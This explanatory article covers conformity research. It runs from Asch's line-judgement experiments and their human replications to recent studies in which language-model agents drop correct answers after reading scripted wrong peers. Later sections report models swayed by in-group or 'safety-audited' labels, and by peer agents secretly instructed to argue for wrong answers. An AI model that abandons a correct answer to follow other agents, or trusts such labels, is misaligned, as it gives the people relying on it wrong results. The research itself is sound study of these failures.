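# Conformity and groupthink in groups of AI agents and in human groups

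## What is conformity, and what did Asch's experiments show?

Conformity means replacing one's own answer with the one other people give, because they give it. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for about a century. It is one of several ways a group can distort its members' judgement. Another is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what goes wrong when committee members put agreement ahead of weighing the alternatives.

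In the last few years, computer scientists have begun to study conformity in language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers now often have several models work on the same task and read each other's answers. A model that reads a wrong answer from the others will sometimes abandon its own correct one. Whether the group catches mistakes or spreads them matters a great deal for moral questions, because moral mistakes are harder to check than arithmetic. Much of the experimental design comes from research on people, particularly a classroom experiment in which they judged the lengths of lines.

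### The line experiment

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, wanted to know what a person does when everyone around him denies something he can plainly see. His *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) describes the procedure. Seven to nine male students sat in two rows in a classroom, facing two white cards. One card showed a single vertical line, the standard. The other showed three lines, numbered 1, 2 and 3, one of which was the same length as the standard. The experimenter explained that the group would make 18 such comparisons and that each person should call out the number of the matching line when his turn came.

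Only one man in the room was a real subject. The rest were confederates, students who had met the experimenter beforehand, rehearsed once and agreed to give the same wrong answer on certain trials. The first of them kept the answers on a small card, and the others followed his lead. They left the second-to-last chair free so that the subject heard almost everyone else before he spoke. Asch told them to speak clearly and firmly but not to argue, look straight at the subject or act surprised at his answers, so almost all the pressure on him came from the answers they gave.

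The confederates answered correctly on the first two trials, and the session looked like a dull eyesight test. On the third trial, they all chose a wrong line. Over the 18 trials, they answered correctly on six, which Asch called neutral trials, and wrongly on twelve, the critical trials. The standard lines were 3 to 8 inches long, and the wrong lines differed from them by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

People who judge these lines alone almost never get them wrong. Asch gave the same comparisons to 37 students who wrote their answers down without hearing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes, and the error rate for the critical comparisons was 0.7%. When a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer, 123 subjects erred in 36.8% of their 1,476 critical judgements.

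That percentage counts every error on a critical trial, including wrong answers that differed from the majority's. On half of the critical trials, the confederates chose the worst of the three lines, and in about a fifth of the errors on those trials, subjects chose the less inaccurate wrong line instead. A strict conformity rate, which counts only the cases in which a subject gives the same wrong answer as the others, would therefore be somewhat lower than Asch's figure.

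Few subjects behaved like the average. Twenty-nine of the 123, nearly a quarter, never yielded. Six yielded on all twelve critical trials, and another 29 yielded on eight to eleven of them. The median subject erred three times. People also settled early into either yielding or holding out. Of the 94 who ever yielded, more than half had done so by the second critical trial, and only 7% first yielded in the second half of the session. To test whether the holdouts would yield if the trials continued, Asch ran a version with 36 critical trials and 19 subjects. The error rate was 37.6% and stayed level after the first trial.

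### The popular reading

Subjects gave the correct answer on 63% of the critical trials, even though everyone else in the room disagreed with them, and 117 of the 123 subjects contradicted the majority at least once. These results don't support the popular view that the study proved a crowd can make anyone say anything. Asch wrote that the facts in front of the subject mattered more than the majority did, and he complained that psychologists had turned a theory of social influence into a theory of submission.

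Friend, Rafferty and Bramel (1990) surveyed American social psychology textbooks and found that most ignored the independent answers in Asch's experiments. Richard Griggs (2015) repeated the survey and found no improvement. Only one of the 20 major textbooks he checked reported that most answers went against the majority, and none mentioned that 95% of subjects had defied it at least once.

Asch is a little to blame for readers remembering the conformity better than the independence. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), the magazine article that made the experiment famous, called it a matter of concern that intelligent young people would call white black. It also warned against underestimating the capacity for independence, but readers remembered that less well. A third of the answers were wrong, which is a very high error rate for a task that people otherwise get right more than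 99% of the time, but most answers were still correct.

### Numbers, allies and deserters

Asch then tested which features of the situation led people to conform. To measure the effect of the majority's size, he varied the number of opponents from one to fifteen.

| Opponents | Wrong answers on critical trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 35.2% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
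| 9 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Asch's subjects could easily ignore one person who disagreed with them, but three people swayed them nearly as much as fifteen did. This is hard to explain if each new voice counts as a fresh piece of evidence, unless subjects suspected that the later speakers were copying the earlier ones. Some told Asch afterwards that they had suspected this.

Whether the majority was unanimous mattered far more than how large it was. When Asch gave subjects an ally, one other person who answered correctly, they made a quarter as many errors as usual. Subjects liked their allies, felt close to them and said the allies gave them confidence. They also denied that the ally had made them independent, but the drop in errors contradicts this.

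An ally both breaks the majority's unanimity and gives the correct answer. To separate these effects, Asch planted a dissenter who was also wrong. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the in-between one, errors dropped by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's milder one. When the majority chose the in-between line and the dissenter chose the worst one, errors fell to 9%. Seeing someone disagree with the group was enough to help subjects resist it, even when the dissenter didn't give the answer they thought was right.

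A partner helped subjects resist the majority for about as long as he stayed on their side. In another version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent during that time. When he then joined the majority, the subjects' errors jumped to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when he instead left the room, saying he had an appointment with the dean.

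Making the majority more wrong had less effect than Asch had hoped. He widened the gap between the lines to find a point where every subject would refuse to go along, but he never found one. Some people still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches. Subjects also conformed when they judged brightness instead of length. When 11 subjects compared two discs, they erred on 39% of critical trials.

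### What the subjects said afterwards

The experimenter interviewed the subject after each session and explained the trick at the end of the interview. These interviews showed that different people gave the same wrong answer for quite different reasons.

Some of those who yielded had decided early that they were the ones at fault. The majority's line still looked wrong to them, but they trusted the judgement of seven people over their own and gave the answer they thought was more accurate. A few did so to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results with what they believed was their bad eyesight. Asch called this yielding at the level of judgement.

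Others had no doubt about the lines but gave answers they knew were false, because they could not bear to stand out and feared that doing so would expose some defect in them. One who had gone along ten times said, "I agreed less because they were right than because I wanted to agree." Asch called this yielding at the level of action. A very small number insisted, apparently in good faith, that they had reported exactly what they saw. Asch doubted that their vision had changed. He thought they had more likely let themselves become confused and then adopted the majority's judgement without noticing. When the experimenter showed subjects the same cards again during the interview, they all judged them correctly.

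The independent subjects were just as mixed. Some were confident, and a few of these enjoyed themselves. Others believed that the majority was probably right but still gave their own answers, because the instructions asked them to say what they saw. So doubt alone does not determine what a person will say, since he may also feel obliged to give the experimenter his own view.

None of this testimony is fully reliable. Asch asked 58 subjects how often they had given the group's answer instead of their own first choice. Almost everyone who had yielded gave too low a number, and the average gap between the actual and reported counts was four trials out of twelve. Ordinary forgetting would have produced overestimates too, but there were none. Asch concluded that people did not want to admit how often they had yielded.

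### Two reasons to go along

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published the same year as Asch's magazine article, Deutsch and Gerard named the two motives that run through these interviews. Under informational influence, a person yields because they accept what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person yields because meeting others' expectations brings approval or fellow feeling, and failing to meet them brings alienation. Psychologists still use the distinction in this form.

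Deutsch and Gerard thought that Asch's experiments mixed the two kinds of influence, and they tried to separate them in a study of 101 students at New York University. They reduced the number of confederates to three and ran two series of 18 comparisons, one with the lines in view and one from memory. Of the 36 comparisons, 24 were critical trials. Subjects who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority. Other subjects sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. They saw lights on a panel that supposedly showed three other participants' answers, but an assistant controlled the lights from a hidden switchboard. These subjects made an average of 5.92 such errors.

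That difference is smaller than one might expect, and most of the effect remains when subjects can't see or hear each other. Deutsch and Gerard point out that many subjects had not grasped that their answers were anonymous, so a test in which everyone understood this might have shown a bigger drop. But they also concluded that people treat the judgements of others as evidence even when nobody can disapprove of them. They add that a measuring or computing machine can influence a person in much the same way, and that one could hardly call this influence normative.

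In a third version, the experimenters made the anonymous strangers a team. They told them that they were one of twenty groups and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. Mean errors rose to 12.47, more than half of the critical trials. Surprisingly, a prize for accuracy had made people much less accurate. Seven of the fifteen subjects said, unprompted, that they had felt an obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence. That is plausible, but a subject might also have reasoned that teammates with tickets at stake were looking harder at the lines, which would make their answers better evidence.

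The strongest remedy in the study was having subjects write down their own judgement on a sheet of paper before they learned anyone else's. These subjects averaged 1.67 errors face to face and 1.37 in the anonymous set-up, even though nobody was going to collect the sheets. Writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial also helped, but less, with an average of 3.90 errors in the anonymous set-up.

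### Saying it and believing it

The two influences differ in why a person yields. Yielding also varies in how far it goes. Public compliance is a change in what a person says, while private acceptance is a change in what the person believes. Deutsch and Gerard made this distinction without using these terms. They wrote that a person can say things he disbelieves because others believe them, and can also accept an opponent's belief as true without wanting to agree with the opponent.

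Normative influence tends to produce compliance, and informational influence tends to produce acceptance, but not always. The doubters in Asch's experiments who stuck to their own answers had privately accepted the majority's view but refused to comply in public. People usually think of conformity as the reverse, public compliance without private acceptance.

Experimenters can tell compliance from acceptance by letting people answer where the group cannot hear them. Asch tried this with 14 subjects who arrived "late" and so had to write their answers down while the majority went on speaking aloud. Errors fell to 12.5% of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate, and no subject erred more than six times. This suggests that a good part of the effect in the main experiment was compliance. However, the sample was small, and the answers were not really private, because all but one of the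 subjects assumed that the experimenter would later compare their sheet with what the others had said. Some of the remaining errors may reflect acceptance, and some may reflect embarrassment in front of the experimenter.

### Has the finding held up?

Asch's subjects were white male American college students with an average age of 20, tested at the start of the 1950s, so his results might not apply to people in general. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching chapter from an organisation that promotes reproducible research, picks out three later studies that address this question, and their results do not all agree.

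The broadest review is a 1996 meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, which pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that had used Asch's line task or something close to it. People conformed in every period and in many places, but the amount varied, so Asch's figure of "about a third" can't be treated as a constant of human nature. In the American studies, conformity had declined since the 1950s. Across countries, it was higher where people put more weight on the group and less on the individual.

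Yet Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) found an error rate close to Asch's when they ran the experiment in Switzerland. Their 210 participants each faced five confederates over ten line comparisons, and erred 33% of the time when the confederates answered wrongly. Among participants who earned a franc for every correct answer, the rate was 25%. So paying for correct answers reduces errors, at least when each person earns the money individually. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to whole teams, errors doubled. Still, the paid participants in Switzerland continued to conform, which counts against the suspicion that subjects yield only because nothing is at stake.

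Franzen and Mader also had the confederates take a united position on political statements, and they report a conformity rate of 38%. This is close to the rate for lines, but it measures something a little different, because a political opinion has no correct answer. The result shows that group pressure also affects people's answers to questions they care about. One of Asch's subjects, who had yielded on every trial, said afterwards that he did not think he would have gone along on a political question.

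Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai (2010) addressed another worry, that confederates are amateur actors and subjects may see through them. They used glasses with polarising filters, so that one person in each group of four saw different lines from the other three and nobody had to pretend. Among their Japanese students, the women in the minority conformed and the men did not. One study with small groups is too little evidence for a general claim about sex differences, but it does show that the effect can appear without any acting.

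Conformity may depend more on who the majority is than on its size or unanimity. Later papers report that when Dominic Abrams and colleagues (1990) varied which group the confederates belonged to, subjects conformed on 58% of trials if the majority came from their own group, 32% if it was neutral, and 8% if it came from another group. If these figures are right, changing the confederates' group label changed the rate by 50 percentage points, more than Asch did by changing the majority's size or breaking its unanimity.

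The result is hard to explain by informational influence alone, because students from another group can see a line as well as anyone. Normative influence explains it more easily, since people care more about the approval of their own group. John Turner and his colleagues proposed another explanation, self-categorisation. They argued that people expect to agree with those they regard as the same kind of person as themselves, so they doubt what they see when those people disagree with them, but not when outsiders do. In this account, the group makes the subject genuinely uncertain. Its supporters cite Asch's interviews, which showed that many subjects had begun to doubt themselves about lines that the experimenter found obvious.

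### How a language model meets its peers

A language model takes in text, called its prompt, and produces text. For practical purposes, the prompt contains all the information the model has about its situation. An agent is a language model that has a task and answers or acts on its own, usually alongside others. A peer is another agent, or anything the prompt presents as one, whose answer the agent can read.

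When people say that an agent "hears" its peers, they mean that a controlling program has copied the peers' answers into its prompt. A minimal prompt might contain a question, three lines stating that Agent 1, Agent 2 and Agent 3 each chose option B, and a request for the model's own choice. The agent has only those three lines to tell it about its peers. It doesn't hear their voices or see their glances, and it won't meet them afterwards. Similarly, Deutsch and Gerard's subjects sat behind partitions and saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel.

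This makes Asch's experiment very easy to copy. The experimenter needs no confederates or rehearsal, only "scripted peers", whose wrong answers he writes in advance and pastes into the prompt. He can add an ally by changing one line, or change which group the majority belongs to by editing a label. He can also ask the same model the same question without peers, as many times as he likes, to learn how it answers alone. Asch could not do this with any one subject, so he had to use a separate group for comparison.

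Agents in real use read answers that nobody has scripted, commonly in multi-agent debate. In the first round, each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers. The controlling program collects the answers and reasons, then sends each agent a new prompt with the question, its own earlier answer and those of its peers. Each agent answers again and may change its answer. The program can repeat this exchange. In the second round, an agent reads its own first answer as text in the prompt, in the same form as its peers' answers.

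Groups of AI agents usually combine their answers into one by majority vote. A program can take the vote after a debate or right after the first round, without any discussion. Voting relies on different agents making different mistakes, so that the mistakes get outvoted. It fails when most of the agents would make the same mistake on their own (a shared error), which can easily happen if they are copies of one model.

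In an invented example, three agents work out what a 100-euro coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20% and, a month later, cuts the new price by 20%. Agent A answers 96 euros, because 20% of 120 is 24. Agents B and C both answer 100 and explain that the rise and the cut cancel out. A vote at this point gives 100, which is wrong.

Now the program shows each agent what the other two wrote. Suppose B checks A's arithmetic, finds the 24 euros and changes its answer to 96. The second vote is then two to one for the right answer, so discussion has corrected the group's error. But A has also read that both peers agree on a different answer, much like a subject of Asch's facing two opponents. If A instead replies that it must have overlooked something and switches to 100, while B and C keep their answers, the second vote is unanimous for the wrong answer. Anyone who saw only that vote would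 be more confident in 100 than the first round justified, and would not know that one agent had calculated correctly.

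## How often do language models give in to a wrong majority?

In the coat example, agent A had the right answer and then saw two peers agree on a wrong one. Several research groups have put language models in A's position thousands of times. The models gave in at rates from near zero to 95%, depending on the model, the question, the information about peers in the prompt, and how the researchers counted giving in.

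### The first copies of Asch's experiment

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The researchers wrote dialogues in which one to nine participants all give the same wrong answer to a question before the model answers. For questions with a right answer, they kept only those the model had answered correctly alone. Their conformity level is the share of these questions on which the model then gave the participants' wrong answer.

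All four models conformed to some degree, and they generally conformed more as the number of participants grew. A long prompt full of wrong answers might confuse a model even without a majority, so Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which they picked each participant's answer at random. Llama-3-8B's accuracy then hardly changed with the number of participants, so the earlier drop in its accuracy came from the participants' agreement.

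Participants also had more influence when they spoke in ordinary sentences ("I think it is King's") than when they gave a bare answer, and more still when they sounded confident. Hesitant wording made two of the models conform less, but it made the other two conform more.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a larger test called BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly reasoning puzzles. They tested 11 models, each answering after six scripted peers. They calculated the conformity rate by taking the questions a model got right alone and finding the share it got wrong after reading the peers' answers, whether or not it picked the same answer as the peers.

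In the version closest to Asch's experiment, with a single round and six wrong peers, Llama3.1-405B answered 10.0% of these questions incorrectly, Llama3-70B 14.7%, GPT-4o 24.4%, Qwen2-72B 28.9% and Gemma2-27B 39.7%. Smaller models did far worse, with Llama3-8B at 61.1% and Qwen2-7B at 95.3%.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where Qwen2-7B was one of the two more resistant models. BenchForm's puzzles are harder than most of the earlier study's questions, and the peers in BenchForm spoke in full sentences. A conformity rate evidently depends on the whole set-up, not just the model.

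In another version of BenchForm, the peers answer correctly for five rounds and then all give the same wrong answer in the last. Llama3-70B gave in 44.4% of the time in this version, up from 14.7%. That is sensible up to a point, since five correct answers are some reason to trust the peers. But Qwen2-72B's rate barely changed, and Gemma2-27B's fell.

### A more recent measurement

These models are now old. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included school science, university exam questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, with each line drawn as a row of equals signs.

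Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the same question again in a fresh prompt that listed seven participants who had all chosen the same wrong letter. The model had to reply with only a letter. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the majority's letter. If it switched to another wrong letter, the question stayed in the total but did not count as conformity.

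The twelve models gave in at an average rate of 13.3%. Soffer and colleagues compare this with about 32% for people, the figure in Asch's first report in 1951 (he reported 36.8% in his fuller 1956 monograph). Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, had a rate of 40.8%, and none of the other eleven exceeded 16.9%.

On Asch's line-comparison task, however, five of the twelve models conformed more often than his subjects did. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and models of that size are bad at comparing the rows of equals signs that represented the lines. When they answered alone, the two smallest models averaged 48% correct, compared with 33% for guessing among three lines, while the models with at least 27 billion parameters averaged 96%.

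Soffer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one change to the instructions, asking the models to write out their reasoning before they answered (called chain-of-thought). The average rate fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Reasoning costs money because the model produces more text, so developers who run many agents sometimes leave it out. The higher rate is therefore still relevant to real systems.

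### Counting the peers

In Asch's experiments, a wrong majority of three people swayed subjects almost as much as a majority of fifteen, and having a single ally cut subjects' errors by three quarters. Neither result applies straightforwardly to language models.

BenchForm's results on majority size tell us little about how often models yield to a wrong majority. When Weng and colleagues reduced the majority from six peers to three, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. Both figures come from a version of the test in which the peers had been wrong for several rounds before the last. In the six-peer case, all the peers then gave the right answer. The 69.9% is the share of questions that the model had got right alone but now got wrong, which is closer to distrust than to conformity.

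In the same set of tests, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers disagreed with the others. The paper's text attributes this result to the version in which the peers turn from right to wrong, but its results table lists 30.0% as the starting rate for the opposite version. So it isn't clear whether the dissenter made the model more conformist or more distrustful.

Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong participants with an ally who gave the correct answer. The models' average conformity rate went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which is no real change. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less when they had an ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but five of the smaller models conformed more, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 9.6 points.

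In the six medium-sized models, the conformity rate was 10.4% with no allies, 13.5% with one, 11.5% with two, 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four. With seven participants, four allies are a majority. These models mostly gave up the wrong answer when it was about to be outvoted, whereas Asch's subjects gave it up when even one person challenged it. The largest models fell in between, with rates that declined steadily from the first ally onwards.

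One result does resemble Asch's finding that subjects made fewer errors when someone dissented from the majority, even if the dissenter was also wrong. When Zhu and colleagues added a peer who gave a different wrong answer, the Llama and Gemma models conformed less. The effect was weaker in the two models that had conformed little to begin with.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tipping point in a more realistic set-up. One agent read the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and made the final decision for the group. The experimenters secretly instructed zero to five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to solve the problem.

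Some of the questions test for social bias. Each gives a short story about two people and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. The clear version of the story includes the answer, while the ambiguous version leaves it out, so the right answer there is that nobody can know. The table gives the share of all questions about race and ethnicity that the deciding agent got right, for GPT-4o and for o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. In both cases, the peers that gave wrong answers were copies of GPT-4o.

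| Wrong peers out of five | GPT-4o, ambiguous | o4-mini, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | o4-mini, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 79% | 88% |
| 4 | 47% | 55% | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 24% | 28% | 52% | 72% |

One or two wrong peers barely lowered either model's accuracy. Three lowered it considerably, and with five, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about half, even when the answer was in the story it had just read. Gemma3 12B, a smaller model, got none of the ambiguous questions about gender right when all five peers were wrong. Reasoning helped o4-mini resist wrong peers on the clear questions but hardly at all on the ambiguous ones.

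These drops are much larger than the rates in the other experiments, probably in part because of the instructions. Ko and colleagues asked the agent to choose its answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to integrate their views into one conclusion. An agent that sides with three peers against two is arguably following its instructions. The results are still relevant to real systems, because developers write similar prompts for agents that summarise the work of others. But they don't show how readily a model abandons its own answer when it hasn't been told to rely on its peers.

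### Who the peers are

When Abrams and colleagues varied which group the confederates belonged to, the share of trials on which people conformed ranged from 8% to 58%. Soffer and colleagues varied group membership for models, using a sentence in the prompt and a label beside each participant's answer. In one version, the model belonged to an arbitrary "Group Blue" and the other participants were labeled as either Blue or Green. In the other two, the participants were labeled as either AI assistants or humans, and as either models of the same family or GPT models.

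The table gives conformity rates averaged over the three divisions. An in-group participant shares the model's label, and an out-group participant has the other label. The ally always gives the correct answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models followed an in-group majority about twice as often as an out-group one. The gap of nine percentage points is much smaller than the fifty points in people, but it appeared in all three divisions. It was largest for the arbitrary division into Blue and Green, where models followed the majority 16.4% of the time when it was Blue like them and 4.2% when it was Green. Swapping the colours made almost no difference.

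A correct ally from the majority's own group had little effect, but a correct ally from the other group strengthened the model's existing tendency. For example, the model chose the wrong answer more often when six in-group participants were wrong and an outsider was right than when all seven participants were in-group and wrong.

When seven AI participants all gave the wrong answer, the models conformed on 17.4% of questions. When one of the seven was instead a human who gave the right answer, they conformed on 20.0%. This difference is small and barely statistically significant, even before correcting for the study's many comparisons. When the models reasoned first, the correct human's presence was associated with a drop in conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%. These results don't establish that models side against humans, but a human reviewer who is alone in being right should not expect much influence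 over agents that answer without reasoning.

Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the effect of the labels but did not remove it. Conformity was 8.1% with in-group majorities and 5.6% with out-group majorities, a reliable difference. Neither rate differed reliably from the rate with an unlabelled majority, but comparing the two labelled versions is fairer because the unlabelled version also lacks the sentence that tells the model about the groups.

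Labels that claim trustworthiness had a stronger effect than colours or family names. Soffer and colleagues described some participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited and others as not. The model conformed on 23.5% of questions when the prompt gave it the same credential as the wrong majority, and on 2.9% when the majority lacked the credential. The study's highest rate, 35.8%, occurred when the majority had the credential and an added ally, who lacked it, gave the correct answer. Nothing in the prompt supported these labels, so anyone who can write a label into a peer's message can shift the model's answer without offering evidence.

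### Better arguments and longer ones

Ko and colleagues varied which model wrote the wrong arguments, but the deciding agent saw its peers only as "agent 1", "agent 2" and so on. When three of the five peers were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B answered 79% of the bias questions correctly if the smaller Qwen2.5 7B had written the wrong arguments, and 69% if copies of itself had.

Ko and colleagues call this the effect of perceived expertise. A simpler description is that more capable models write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. A reader who responds to an argument's quality isn't necessarily giving in to social influence.

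A more capable model's wrong arguments aren't always more persuasive, though. Gemma3 12B got 86% of the bias questions right when GPT-4o, the stronger model, had written the wrong arguments, but only 76% when copies of Gemma3 12B had written them. Copies of one model already share errors, and in a group they may also find each other's wrong arguments unusually persuasive.

Wrong arguments were also more persuasive when they were longer. A single wrong peer had had little influence, but when Ko and colleagues lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points on the clear bias questions. Its accuracy hardly changed on the ambiguous ones. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B lost three to four points on both types of question.

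When three wrong peers claimed authority, used formal-looking logic or appealed to emotion, the larger, more capable model lost up to seven more points on the ambiguous questions. The smaller model lost no more points and sometimes did slightly better.

### How tempting the wrong answer is

All of these experiments use older or smaller models than the leading ones of autumn 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They had the models fill in a missing word because they wanted a task as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person. In one of their ten sentences, "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled" despite protests and scientific evidence.

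A language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked each question 100 times. First, they let the model fill in the blank freely and noted which words it used at least five times. Then they made multiple-choice questions, each offering a pair of these words and two poor alternatives. The model answered 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word from the pair that the model had chosen less often alone.

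Their measure is the conformity shift, the share of trials in which the model chooses the participants' word after reading their answers, minus the share in which it chooses that word without reading them. Suppose a model on its own chooses "relentless" in 80 of 100 trials and "senseless" in the other 20. After reading that ten participants all said "senseless", it chooses "senseless" in 65 of 100 new trials. The conformity shift is 65 − 20 = 45 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the measure would also count as conformity the 20 choices that the model would have made anyway.

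In this invented case, a shift of 45 points means a conformity rate of 56%, not 45%, because only 80 of the original choices could move towards the participants' word, and a net 45 of them did. If the model had chosen "senseless" 45 times to begin with, the shift could have been at most 55 points, even if the model had followed the participants every time.

When the model already used both words spontaneously, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten, and it changed little between five and ten. The models differed widely. With ten participants, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73, but each figure is based on only eight questions. Gemini 4 Argon had only two, because it rarely varied its words.

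The shift depended heavily on which word the participants chose. With ten participants, it was 30 points for words that the model had never used but that were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 points for words somewhat further away, and zero for words that changed the meaning of the sentence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested 60 questions that set a model's favourite word against one of these distant words, and the participants produced no significant shift toward the distant word in any of them. Asch never found a point at which the majority was too wrong for anyone to follow, but there seems to be one for these models on this task.

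None of this shows a frontier model giving up a correct answer. The sentences have no correct answers, and "senseless" is a good word for the destruction of a rainforest. A person who is torn between two good words and picks the one ten others prefer hasn't made a mistake. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model a long way from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. That is worth worrying about, but they tested only single steps.

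### Why the rates are hard to compare with Asch's

The 13.3% figure and Asch's figure of a third of all answers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that models are more independent than people.

Asch counted every error on a critical trial, while Soffer and colleagues counted only switches to the majority's answer. Asch's 37% is the share of judgements on critical trials that were wrong, but Weng and colleagues misdescribe it as the share of people who went along at least once.

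A bigger problem is that subjects differ in how well they know the answer. People who judged Asch's lines alone were right more than 99% of the time, so almost every error in the group was one they would not have made alone. Models are tested on questions they often get wrong even when alone. Researchers deal with this by keeping only the questions a model answered correctly alone, but a correct answer can be a lucky guess.

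If a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will guess about 12 or 13 correctly. About 62 questions then pass the filter for correct answers, and a fifth of those are guesses. If the model follows the majority whenever it guessed, but only then, its conformity rate will be 20%, even though it kept every answer it knew.

In these experiments, language models tended to conform more on harder questions. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and found that it conformed most in the subjects where its accuracy was lowest, with a correlation of −0.78. Soffer and colleagues found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. In a test of 23 models, Hussain and Nielbo report conformity rates of 22.8% on MMLU and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure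 factual questions. A single conformity rate for language models therefore means very little unless we know how hard the questions were.

The form of the answer matters as well. Asch's subjects only called out a number, but they could look at the lines and think before they spoke. A model that has to reply at once with a single letter cannot write out any reasoning first, and the fall from 13.3% to 6.7% shows how much difference that reasoning makes. The model also starts each trial with no memory of earlier ones, whereas Asch's subjects met twelve unanimous wrong answers in one session and remembered how they had responded before.

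Asch's main experiment is the wrong human benchmark for these experiments, because the models have no audience that could disapprove of their answers or remember them. A better one is Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous version, in which subjects made errors on about a quarter of the critical trials. When Asch's latecomers wrote their answers down, the rate was 12.5%, almost the same as the models' average. That match is surely a coincidence, since the tasks are so different, but it shows that much of the apparent gap between people and models could come from people having to answer in front of others.

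Finally, the peers are scripted. A model receives its peers' answers as text either way and can't tell whether any single message is scripted, so Soffer and colleagues argue that scripting matters little. But the content of the answers can differ, because an experimenter can pick any wrong option, while real agents tend to make plausible mistakes and give reasons for them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models shifted most towards plausible answers, and Ko and colleagues found that wrong peers were more persuasive when their arguments were better and longer. The seven participants behind the 13.3% figure gave only a letter, with no argument, so agents that read each other's real work may well give in more often than that.

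## Do models yield for the reasons people do?

Asch's subjects gave the same wrong answers for different reasons, which he learned by asking them. Asking a model helps less, because models usually justify a changed answer with arguments about the question and rarely mention the text that changed it, as Hu and Qu found in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026). Researchers therefore have to infer a model's reasons from how its answers vary with its prompt and training.

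Models may yield to their peers for three main reasons. A model may treat its peers' answers as evidence, it may imitate the deference in the human writing it was trained on, or the training that makes chat assistants pleasant to use may have made it agreeable with everyone. More than one of these explanations could be true, but yielding would be sensible only if the model treats the answers as evidence and weighs them well.

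### When yielding is reasonable

Suppose an agent faces a question with four options. It gives A an 80% chance of being right and splits the rest equally among B, C and D, about 6.7% each. Four peers then all answer B. Each peer is right 70% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 10% of the time.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to change its mind. It multiplies each option's starting probability by the probability of seeing the peers' answers if that option were right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A peer says B with probability 0.7 if B is right and 0.1 if A is right, so each independent peer who says B multiplies the odds of B against A by seven.

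A starts out 12 times as likely as B. After one peer, the odds are 12 to 7 in A's favor. A second peer puts B ahead by 49 to 12, and after four the odds are 2,401 to 12, which makes B about 99% likely. An agent that still stuck to A would be making a mistake.

But the agent can multiply by seven four times only if the peers err independently. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the last three answers add nothing to the first, and the agent should multiply by seven only once. A is then still the most likely answer, at about 57%, and B is at 33%.

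Even a slight suspicion of copying should make the agent much more cautious, because copying would also produce unanimity. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the four peers are all repeating a single answer, and that otherwise they are independent. B's probability then drops from 99% to 67%. If the chance is one in three, A and B are about equally likely.

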